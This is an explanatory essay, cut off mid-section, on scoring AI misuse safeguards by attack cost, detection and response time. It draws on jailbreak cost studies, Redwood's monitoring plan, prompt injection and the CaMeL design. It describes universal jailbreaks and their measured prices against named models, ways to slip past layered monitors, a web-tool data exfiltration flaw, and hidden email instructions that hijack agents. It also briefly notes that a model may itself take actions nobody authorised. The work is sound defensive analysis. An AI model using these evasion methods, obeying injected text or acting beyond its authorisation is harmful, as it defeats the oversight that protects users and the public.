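# Judging AI safeguards by attack cost and detection speed

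## What an AI safeguard is and how its strength can be scored

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using an AI system to do harm, or keeps the system from doing harm on its own. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for abuse, and guard the files that hold the model. Attackers often get round these measures. The UK AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by late 2025 it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. Anyone deciding whether a model is fit for release therefore needs a way to measure how strong an imperfect safeguard is. One approach comes from computer security, where engineers expect every defence to be attacked and some attacks to succeed. They judge a defence by what an attack costs, how long it takes, and how soon the defender notices and responds.

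### Controls, threat models and jailbreaks

Security engineers call any measure meant to stop, slow, reveal or limit an attack a *control*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security control* as "a protection measure for a system". NIST treats "safeguard" as a synonym and includes management rules, staff vetting and locked rooms as well as software. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model, and it does not cover protection against model theft. It makes more sense to call any control on an AI system a safeguard, including theft protection, because most of the other safeguards no longer apply once a thief has copied the model.

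A safeguard's strength depends on the attacker it faces. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by does little against someone with an angle grinder. A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what means they have and what they want, and the AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers and the assumptions whenever they state what a safeguard must achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, shows how threat models differ by type of harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI separates a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one, and it considers lone individuals, state programmes and insiders separately. For cyberattacks, it works from scenarios such as the disruption of industrial control systems and assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time or money each would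 take. The attacker can also be the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two routes to severe harm, a malicious user and the model taking actions that nobody authorised.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work once, on one question, and cause little more than embarrassment. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can reuse it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, Xander Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. The difference matters because serious projects take many steps. OpenAI worries more about persistent probing than about a single answer slipping past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated,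 tailored troubleshooting. Developers and governments use a *red team*, people or programs that attack a system on the defender's behalf, to find such weaknesses before criminals do.

### One harmful request, from account to answer

Suppose a user uses a jailbreak to ask a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, to find a flaw in a water utility's control software and write code to exploit it. Astra is the main example here because OpenAI describes its safeguard layers at some length.

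Some safeguards depend on the user's account and apply before the model responds. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity help for users it has vetted, and this user has not applied. If the account has been marked as higher risk because of earlier behaviour, the model follows a stricter policy and declines most "dual-use" work, which can help both defenders and attackers.

The next part is the *classifiers*, programs that score text for danger. A fast one checks whether the conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower and more capable model works out which category of threat a response belongs to, and blocks the response if the risk is high. Using two stages saves money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which the first stage passes only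 about a tenth of traffic to the more expensive second stage. False alarms also matter, because each one affects a customer with a legitimate question. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the final version in the paper flagged 0.05%.

If the request reaches the model, the next safeguard is *refusal training*. During training, the developer showed the model harmful requests, including disguised ones, and rewarded it for declining them. A jailbreak targets this layer first. If it works and the model starts to answer, other classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears it. Because an answer can also look harmless to a filter that checks it without the question, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the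 input filter with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with its prompt.

A safeguard can pass a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system handed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The user still gets a reply, but from a model less able to do the dangerous part. Anthropic found that with this handover in place, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

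The water-utility attacker might want the model to carry out the intrusion as well as write the code. A model that runs programs and uses other tools on a user's behalf is an *agent*, and limits on its permissions can serve as a safeguard. OpenAI's guide *Cybersecurity checks* tells software developers to review each proposed tool call against an approved scope, hold risky steps for a human decision, and enforce boundaries on files and networks independently of the model. Unlike refusals, those boundaries still work after a jailbreak, because the model cannot reach a machine if the network gives it no route there. Astra also runs under a monitor that looks for actions the user never authorised. Because the monitor works alongside the agent, OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before it intervenes.

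Even if every other safeguard has failed and the user has the code, the developer may still have a record. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and the consequences range from closer monitoring to a ban. When software uses OpenAI's models over the internet, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, so that further requests return an error code. Customers who think this is a mistake can appeal within a seven-day period. If a business has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. Because these measures can only stop future answers, account monitoring is more useful against a long project than against a single question.

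An attacker might skip the sequence by stealing the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI guards against this with encryption, access controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and monitoring for attempts to copy the weights out.

### What an open-weight model lacks

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, run them on their own machines and alter them. Almost every safeguard in the sequence above depends on the developer running the servers. A user with a private copy has no account to lose, and no company sees the conversation. Classifiers may come with the download, but the user can switch them off. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the AI Security Institute found that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Attackers also have what the Institute calls full information, because they can study the model's inner workings for as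 long as they like. When someone discovers a weakness, the developer cannot patch the copies already downloaded.

One safeguard that may survive the release is for developers to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, because the model may then never learn the dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this works, but thinks it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

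### Pass or fail, success rate, attack cost

The simplest way to score a safeguard is to test whether the system meets a fixed standard. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working for FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, set such a standard in *AI Security Leaderboard*. A model fails if known or easily discovered jailbreaks from a defined set can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They acknowledge that a fail shows the developer has neglected defences that others already use, but a pass does not show that the model is secure. The set also leaves out methods that adjust to the target's responses, which would be used by an *adaptive attacker*, someone who studies the defence and changes method accordingly.

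A finer score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that defeat the safeguard. OpenAI ran a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks against its models without their production classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the attack success rates were 8.5% and 41%. The gap is partly an artefact, because the prompts came from programs instructed to jailbreak earlier models. A developer can also lower the rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, so evaluators also need to measure the share of harmless requests it allows. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

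A success rate also doesn't account for how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts (*p* = 0.01), the attacker has about a 10% chance of success with ten attempts, 63% with a hundred, and 95% with three hundred. Refusal training and classifiers reduce *p*, while bans limit *n* or make each further attempt more expensive. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks in a given budget. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because attackers learn from their failures and repeat tricks that work.

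Two chatbots can block the same share of harmful requests without being equally safe. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, disguised in various ways, to each of two chatbots, Alder and Birch, and each blocks 990. The ten that got past Alder all used one free trick from a public forum. A beginner can get it working on any request within ten minutes, and nobody at the company notices. The ten that got past Birch came from a specialist who spent five weeks on the problem and was repeatedly banned, each time needing a new identity and a new payment card. At $100 an hour and forty hours a week, the labour alone cost $20,000, not counting the accounts.

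Alder and Birch differ in *attack cost*, the money, time, skill and access an attacker needs to defeat a control, and *detection time*, the time from the start of an attack until the defender notices it. Timm and colleagues put a dollar value on attack cost. They tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models, and called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would have missed. The search found no universal combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower bound on the cost for those models. The attacker's skill also affects the cost. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 combinations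 put together by experts.

Other testers measure a safeguard's strength by the hours it takes to break it. Cunningham and colleagues' red team found four jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers and drew answers in substantial detail to every test question, after an average of 27 hours of work. The team found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. This suggests that the exchange classifier is a stronger defence, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, and the testers reported their own hours. Davies, who also measures attacks by time, calls it "a pretty rough metric".

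### Where opinions divide

On the *cost-and-time view*, a control's value depends on the resources an attacker needs to defeat it and how fast the defender detects the defeat and responds. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* applies this view to AI by having developers estimate the effort an attacker would need, use that estimate in a model of real-world risk, and keep revising it after release.

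On the *guarantee view*, a control counts as a safeguard only if it rules out a class of attacks under stated assumptions. A high attack cost is not enough, because it reflects only the attackers who have tried so far, and the next one may know a cheaper attack.

*Measurement sceptics* hold that nobody can estimate attack cost, or the time an attack takes to succeed, well enough to support a decision. The number of hours a red team needs depends on who does the testing and what they already know, so a precise figure may inspire more confidence than it deserves.

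These camps disagree about whether anyone can measure the cost of breaking a safeguard, whether that cost stays high once attackers use AI themselves and share their methods, whether defenders can detect and stop attacks in time, and whether a costlier attack means less harm or just sends the attacker elsewhere.

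## The case for judging controls by attack cost and detection speed

Makers of burglary safes accept that a patient thief with good tools will get in, so they sell safes rated by how long they resist attack. Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing company now called UL Solutions, has technicians attack a sample safe for a fixed time. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels for gun safes. At the lowest, one technician works for five minutes with common hand tools. At the middle level, two technicians with carbide drills and pressure devices have ten minutes to try to make an opening of six square inches. At the highest, the attack lasts ten minutes with the most advanced tools, and any opening must be no larger than two square inches. UL (2009) lists separate classes for commercial safes in its standard for burglary-resistant safes. Technicians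 attack the door of a TL-15 safe with tools for 15 minutes, and the door and body of a TXTL-60X6 safe with tools, torches and explosives for an hour.

A shopkeeper can use such a rating without believing that the safe is impregnable. If a guard answers the alarm within ten minutes, a safe that holds for fifteen is good enough. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) suggests that computer security could learn from this approach. Designers of safes specify the attacker's tools and skill with a precision that computer security rarely attempts. They also grade attacks by the evidence left behind. A forced entry leaves obvious damage, a covert entry leaves traces that only an expert would find, and a surreptitious entry leaves no evidence. When a safe holds secret papers, discovering a break-in quickly can matter almost as much as preventing it.

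Ratings can understate how long a burglar would need, because the testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on sale. The best commercial class is rated for an hour, and some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, but a burglar facing a zero-minute container in a real office may need an hour or more. Blaze cautioned that a rating is a rough minimum only until someone invents a better tool, and that it covers only one way in. Most commercial safes have locks that the standards classify as secure against non-experts, but a person who knows the technique can open them without leaving a mark, however thick the door.

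### Work factor and compromise recording

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had misgivings about carrying these habits over to computers. Their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is best known for eight design principles, such as giving each program only the privileges it needs. They offered the principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. A secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, the designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also added two principles from physical security, which they thought applied to computers only imperfectly.

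*Work factor* is the cost of getting round a mechanism, which the designer compares with the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would finish in under half a second. The designer can therefore work out before any attack that the password is adequate against the person but useless against the computer.

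A designer can count the guesses an attacker would need, but many computer defences have no systematic attack whose steps can be counted. An attacker gets past them by waiting for the hardware to fail or by searching for a programmer's mistake, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take.

*Compromise recording* means making sure that the owner finds out about a break-in, even if nothing prevents it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, which shows the owner that there was a break-in. The owner can then respond, as an army can draw up a new battle plan if it knows the old one has leaked. They doubted this principle too, because a computer intruder usually breaks nothing physical, and a clever one can alter the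 records that would have revealed the intrusion.

Richard Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that most analysts and developers had nevertheless embraced both ideas. Event logs had become an essential part of every secure system, and engineers knew of enough kinds of flaws to apply work factor well beyond passwords. But he conceded that work factors often can't be compared, because guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server take different kinds of effort.

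Jailbreaking a model is more like searching for a programmer's mistake than guessing a password, so the 1975 doubt about work factor applies to AI almost unchanged. The doubt about records is weaker for a hosted chatbot. A user who jailbreaks one gets an answer but no control of the developer's servers, and so has no obvious way to erase the conversation log. An agent with broad permissions on the machine that keeps the log is a more serious problem.

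### The race between attacker and defender

In *Time-based security explained* (1998), the American security consultant Winn Schwartau published a rule that combined delay and discovery. He told readers of Times Higher Education that he had worked it out with a companion.

To derive it, start a clock when the attack begins. The attacker succeeds after the *protection time*, P, also called the time to compromise. The defender notices after the detection time, D, and takes a further *response time*, R, to stop the attack. The defender wins if D + R runs out before P does:

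P > D + R

When the inequality fails, the attacker has a free hand for D + R − P.

Schwartau illustrated the rule with a jewellery shop in the US defence newsletter IAnewsletter (2001). A thief can get through the shop's plate-glass window with one hammer blow, so P = 0. A sensor detects the crash within a second, so D = 1. The alarm takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who take 20 seconds to assess the call and 20 to assign a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. Cautious robbers plan for the quickest response, so R = 120. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner and the insurer can ask what thieves could take in that time.

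If the owner instead fits a window that withstands four minutes of hammering, police who take 120 seconds arrive with 119 seconds to spare. If the car needs its full four minutes, R rises to 300 seconds and the thieves have 61 seconds inside. The window is equally strong in both cases, so the owner can't tell from its strength alone whether the shop is safe.

For an office network, Schwartau allowed ten seconds for software to detect an intrusion, two minutes to alert an administrator, five minutes for the administrator to reach a suitable computer and two minutes to fix the fault, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Buying a detector that works in one second would save nine seconds, while keeping someone on duty at the computer would save five minutes. In some organisations the alert alone could take 64 hours, roughly from Friday evening to Monday morning.

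Schwartau set P at zero for the network as well, because he thought nobody could measure how long its defences would hold. This is a strength of his method, because a manager who distrusts every estimate of protection time can still measure how long detection and response take, and work to shorten both. But with P at zero, P > D + R can never be true, so the calculation shows only how long an intruder would be free to act, not whether the network is secure.

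*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, describes a "time race" that begins when an intruder triggers a sensor. An intruder with enough time can get through any barrier, so a barrier is useful only if some of its delay remains after the alarm goes off. Rearranging the rule as P − D > R shows that this remaining delay must be longer than the response time. If a vault wall takes an hour to drill through but the only sensor is inside the vault, a guard who can arrive in ten minutes will still be too late.

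The rule assumes that the defender notices every attack, because an unnoticed attack has no detection time. It also assumes that the response works and that P describes the fastest attacker the defender is likely to face. It works best where harm builds up over time. Schwartau left insider attacks aside and acknowledged that the rule applies differently to secrecy than to keeping a service running. A website knocked offline recovers once the attack stops, but the defender cannot undo the theft of a document. A developer likewise cannot take back a dangerous answer from a chatbot.

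*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turned the rule into a mathematical game in which an attacker and a defender each try to control a system for as much of the time as possible. The attacker strikes once every *a* days, and each attack takes P days to succeed. The defender checks for a break-in every *c* days. If a check comes after the attack has succeeded, the defender needs D days to identify the break-in and R days to restore the system. Every attack, check and repair costs money.

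If the defender checks often, meaning that *c* is no more than *a* − P − D − R, the share of time the defender controls the system is

1 − (*c*/2 + D + R)/*a*

P no longer affects the share of time the defender is in control, because stronger protection delays the intruder's period of control without shortening it. After a successful attack, the next check comes on average half a checking interval later, and the intruder keeps control for another D + R days after that. If the attacker strikes every 100 days, the defender checks every 30, P is 10 days, and D and R are 5 days each, the defender is in control 75% of the time. Doubling P leaves that share unchanged, while cutting D and R to 2 days each raises it to 81%.

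If the defender checks rarely, meaning that *c* is at least *a* + P + D + R, the share is

(*a*/2 + P)/*c*

With an attack every 30 days, a check every 100 days and the original values of P, D and R, the defender is in control 25% of the time. Doubling P raises this to 35%, but shortening D or R has no effect. In this model, a company should spend its money on stronger protection if it rarely looks for intruders, and on a faster response if it looks constantly.

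The model is more pessimistic than Schwartau's rule because it assumes that the defender cannot detect an attack in progress and can only limit how long an intruder stays. Farhang and Grossklags also hold P, D and R constant and assume that the defender eventually detects every completed attack. They looked for real values and judged the state of timing data "severely lacking". Of 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database, only five had an exact figure for how long the intruders took to get data out.

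### When an attack pays

A control can also work before the race starts, by making the attack a bad bargain. The economist Gary Becker studied crime in 1968 as a rational response to incentives, and *A Simulation Model of IS Security* applies that approach to people who attack computer systems. In its simplest form, an attack pays when

pV > C + qL

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the attack cost, q the chance of being caught and L the penalty.

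Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing $100,000 and a 20% chance of being caught and facing a penalty worth $200,000. The expected gain is $50,000 and the expected penalty is $40,000, so the attack is profitable only if it costs less than $10,000. At a cost of $20,000, the attacker expects to lose $10,000, and a rational attacker would not try. If a cheaper method cuts the cost to $2,000, the expected profit is $8,000.

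A defender can offset that fall in cost by raising the chance of capture from 20% to just over 24%, which makes the attack unprofitable. This is a strong reason to judge attack cost and detection together, since improving one can make up for a weakness in the other. However, a higher chance of capture only helps if somebody can impose the penalty. If the attacker is in a country that will not extradite, L may be close to zero, and then the attack cost alone has to exceed $50,000.

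An attack also becomes more profitable when it works on many victims. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, studied thieves who exploit a single flaw in software that many organisations have installed. If an attack costs $20,000 to develop and works on ten similar targets, the cost per target is $2,000, so a theft that is unprofitable against one company can be profitable against ten. The same economics apply to a universal jailbreak. Repairing the flaw quickly after the first theft prevents the other nine, which fits Schechter and Smith's argument that organisations protect themselves better by helping to protect one another.

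Deterrence depends on what attackers believe. The military handbook recommends visible guards and good lighting partly because they make intruders expect to be seen. A monitoring system that nobody knows about may catch people, but it will not deter them. A group that wants to cause mass death may not care about prison, so the inequality is a poor guide to whether it will try. A high attack cost can still stop such a group if it lacks the money or the skill.

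### Preventing catastrophe with models that attackers can jailbreak

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, applied this reasoning to the misuse of AI. Its essay *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024) starts from the observation that researchers had spent ten years trying to make models resist attack and had made slow progress. It argues that a developer might not need a model that resists every jailbreak, because it might be enough to catch the people who use jailbreaks.

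The argument depends on how much help an attacker needs. Redwood imagined a small group without top experts that wants to build a biological weapon and keeps getting stuck. To finish the project, the group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which means asking hundreds or possibly thousands of questions. Each question gives the developer another chance to notice. In Schwartau's terms, the length of the project provides the protection time, even if every refusal fails.

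Redwood proposed removing biology data from the main model's training and offering a separate biology model to users who prove their identity, for example with a passport. That model would cost perhaps five times as much, to pay for the monitoring and discourage casual use. Several different AI monitors would score each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would ban anyone the experts caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak, so attackers could not keep practising on the real system.

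Monitors can miss most dangerous exchanges and still catch an attacker who needs many of them. Suppose human reviewers can read only one exchange in a thousand, and the monitors have a 5% chance of picking out any given dangerous exchange. If the attacker's project takes 100 such exchanges, the developer has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching the attacker before it is complete. On average, the first catch comes at the twentieth exchange.

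The chance of a catch depends on how many questions are needed. It falls to 79% if 30 are enough and to 40% if 10 are enough. Redwood acknowledged that a model might instead help through a few brilliant suggestions. It thought this probably mattered less, but called it a possible crux.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a trick that gets past the monitors once works every time, asking a hundred questions is no riskier than asking one. Redwood said its plan would fail against someone who could consistently jailbreak the model and all its monitors. It proposed making the monitors fail in different ways by building them on different models and showing some of them only the question or only the answer. It also wanted the developer to test the plan with several red teams that included experts in biology and in language models. The system would pass if the teams had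 a very high chance of being caught when they put about 50 varied weapons questions to it.

Even a 0.6% failure rate is too high if enough people try. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Redwood's answer was to set a limit in advance. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapons attempts involving the model, the developer would either shut down the biology service or pay for much more reliable monitoring. The developer can then use detection both to remove individual attackers and to learn how many there are.

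Cybercrime needs a different calculation. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. Redwood suggested that keeping damage under $100 million might require holding criminal use below about 100,000 queries, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. A developer can therefore tolerate far more misses, but it cannot move all programming help to a separate service, and it may not know who its users are.

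Much of this plan now resembles ordinary practice, such as OpenAI's vetting, account reviews and bans. Redwood also suggested passing doubtful questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic later did with Claude Fable 5. Redwood wanted to show that safeguards no stronger than those of GPT-4 or Claude 2 could be enough, but developers made their models much harder to jailbreak in addition to monitoring them. The plan never covered open-weight models, and Redwood thought that letting customers retrain a hosted model would make monitoring considerably harder.

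Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company planned from the start for its classifiers to fail sometimes. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks difficult, detect those that got through and fix the weakness quickly, for example by generating similar jailbreaks and training the classifiers on them.

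Anthropic applied the same thinking to protecting the model's weights. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that copying such large files would take long enough to give the security team a chance to step in. If the weights filled one terabyte and the network let out ten megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours, and a team that could detect and respond to the theft within a few hours would be fast enough to stop it. On a connection a thousand times faster, the copying would take less than two minutes.

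The strategy has since changed in detail and spread to other risks. By 2026 Anthropic had developed the exchange classifier, and at the launch of Fable 5 its safeguards also covered some cybersecurity requests. Measurements are needed to determine how much harder these changes make an attack and how fast developers actually find the attacks that succeed.

### Designing for an attack that succeeds

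An engineer who expects a defence to fail sometimes will pay to strengthen it and also for things that are useful only after it has failed, starting with records. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that users quickly notice a mistake that locks them out, whereas a mistake that lets an intruder in can go unseen for a long time. Similarly, with AI safeguards, a chemistry student may complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but nobody complains about a jailbreak that works. Developers therefore need logs, and someone has to read a sample of the conversations that raised no alarm. For this reason, Redwood suggested reviewing some exchanges at random as well as the most suspicious ones.

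Being able to revoke access matters just as much, and is harder than it sounds. Saltzer and Schroeder described an owner who realises that a file is sensitive while someone else is using it. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may wreck legitimate work. An AI developer faces the same choice whenever an account looks suspicious and no human has checked it yet. Redwood proposed pausing users who had many exchanges awaiting review, which interrupts an attacker but also delays an innocent customer. OpenAI's temporary revocation, with its right of appeal, is a similar compromise.

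Smith defines *defence in depth* as independent layers that an attacker must defeat one after another. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if the same attacks beat both layers, 10% still get through. Layers also give defenders time to respond. A weak outer layer with a good alarm can be more useful than a strong one without an alarm, because the response starts while the attacker still has to get through the inner layers. For example, a filter that a determined user can beat in an hour is still useful if the failed attempts during that hour alert a reviewer to the account.

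Fast detection doesn't help if nobody is ready to act. Farhang and Grossklags open with the example of a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 and took it to Geneva. He told ground control what he was doing, so detection was fast. But the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8 a.m.

Companies can be just as unprepared. Schwartau had seen firms come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no procedure for dealing with it. He advised managers to agree in advance on the response to each kind of alarm, so that an administrator could act without first finding someone to give permission. In the same issue of IAnewsletter, Michael Davis and Melissa Hathaway described how the US military's network defence task force practised. Staff drafted a plan for a particular crisis, rehearsed it in a two-to-four-hour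 exercise, then revised it. They held these exercises every month and sometimes called people in without warning. An AI developer could do the same by giving a red team a working jailbreak without telling the monitoring staff, and timing how long the team's account stays open.

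## The case that only guarantees count

Timing how long a red team's account stays open is useful only if the attacker has an account. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker may never deal with the developer. They put instructions into an email or a web page, and an AI agent working for someone else reads the text and obeys it as if its user had typed it. Simon Willison (2022), the programmer who named prompt injection, argued in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that a defence which stops 99% of such attacks is no good, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. In line with the guarantee view, he wants a control that rules out the whole class of attack when engineers apply it correctly.

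### What a 1% gap is worth

A defence that blocks 99% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and bans can't limit the number of attempts if the attacker needs no account. Someone who sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail has made 10,000 attempts before anyone can react, and with a 1% failure rate about 100 of them work. To keep the chance of even one success across those 10,000 emails below 1%, the defence could fail no more than about once in a million attempts.

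Tests of ordinary size cannot show that failures are that rare. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test of "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks each action of its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison's commentary, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports that none of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. If 720 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.4%. At 0.4%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Even the 0.4% limit is optimistic, because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios and so were not fully independent.

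The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Nineteen days after writing about the result, Willison reported an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. Willison later accepted that it was not strictly a prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions. The two figures can therefore both be right, but a guarantee limited to prompt injection might not have covered Rehberger's attack either. Rehberger advised running agents in a *sandbox*, which restricts their files and network connections whatever the model does.

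Some harms also happen too fast for detection to help. If an agent can send a payment or a private file in one step, what Schwartau calls the protection time is about a second, and no alarm and response will be quicker. Noticing the theft may protect the next victim, but not the first.

Willison's standard depends on the stakes. In June 2026 he described a challenge in which 2,000 people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it, and every attempt failed. He thought this suggested that developers had made attacks much harder through the way they train their models, but he still advised against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. He had conceded in 2022 that stopping 95% of attacks might be good enough for some applications.

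### How programmers closed SQL injection

Programmers have closed a class of attack before. Websites use a language called SQL to give commands to their databases, and many used to build each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a form. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Filters for suspicious text will miss some attacks and block some innocent visitors. A *parameterised query* sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. After a decade of breaches and better defaults, they are now rare on websites.

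Willison (2025) says that parameterised queries work 100% of the time, in reply to people who often tell him that no security fix does. A programmer may forget to use one, but once somebody reports the mistake, the repair is known and complete. By contrast, a developer can train a filter on an attack it missed and still not know what else gets through. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the number or skill of the attackers.

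Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude chatbot in 2026. Anthropic had used a fixed rule to limit which addresses Claude's web tool could visit, so that an attacker could not smuggle out private data in a web address. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found an exception in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic could see exactly which part of the rule was wrong and, as Willison recounts, fixed this by removing the exception.

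David C doubts that anyone will cure prompt injection inside the model. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training can make it favour the user's instructions but can't guarantee that it always will. He therefore advises developers to assume that attackers can fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do if they succeed. He also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. His advice combines the two views, with fixed limits around the model and monitoring for whatever those limits still permit.

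### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, an attempt to build such limits. It extends a design Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

A *privileged model* reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the document's name, extracts Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it. Ordinary software called the interpreter then runs the program. At the two extraction steps, the interpreter passes the notes to a *quarantined model*, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model returns a value, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without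 showing it to the privileged model.

Now suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards an inbox, and nothing the quarantined model returns can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and untrusted text cannot add to it.

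The attacker can still change a value. If the notes give the attacker's address as Bob's, the program runs as written and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this weakness. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL deals with it by tagging every value. The tags, called *capabilities*, record where a value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small function that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy might allow sending documents to addresses the user already trusts, and ask the user before sending to any other.

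CaMeL protects the plan against any wording of an attack, including wordings nobody has thought of, but its protection of the values is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and the risk that users who face constant approval requests will start approving everything. Anthropic's work on auto mode suggests that this risk is serious. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. CaMeL's requests might be rarer and easier to judge, but if a policy leaves the decision to a tired user, that user may be a weaker control than the classifiers that Willison distrusts.

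### The cost in completed tasks

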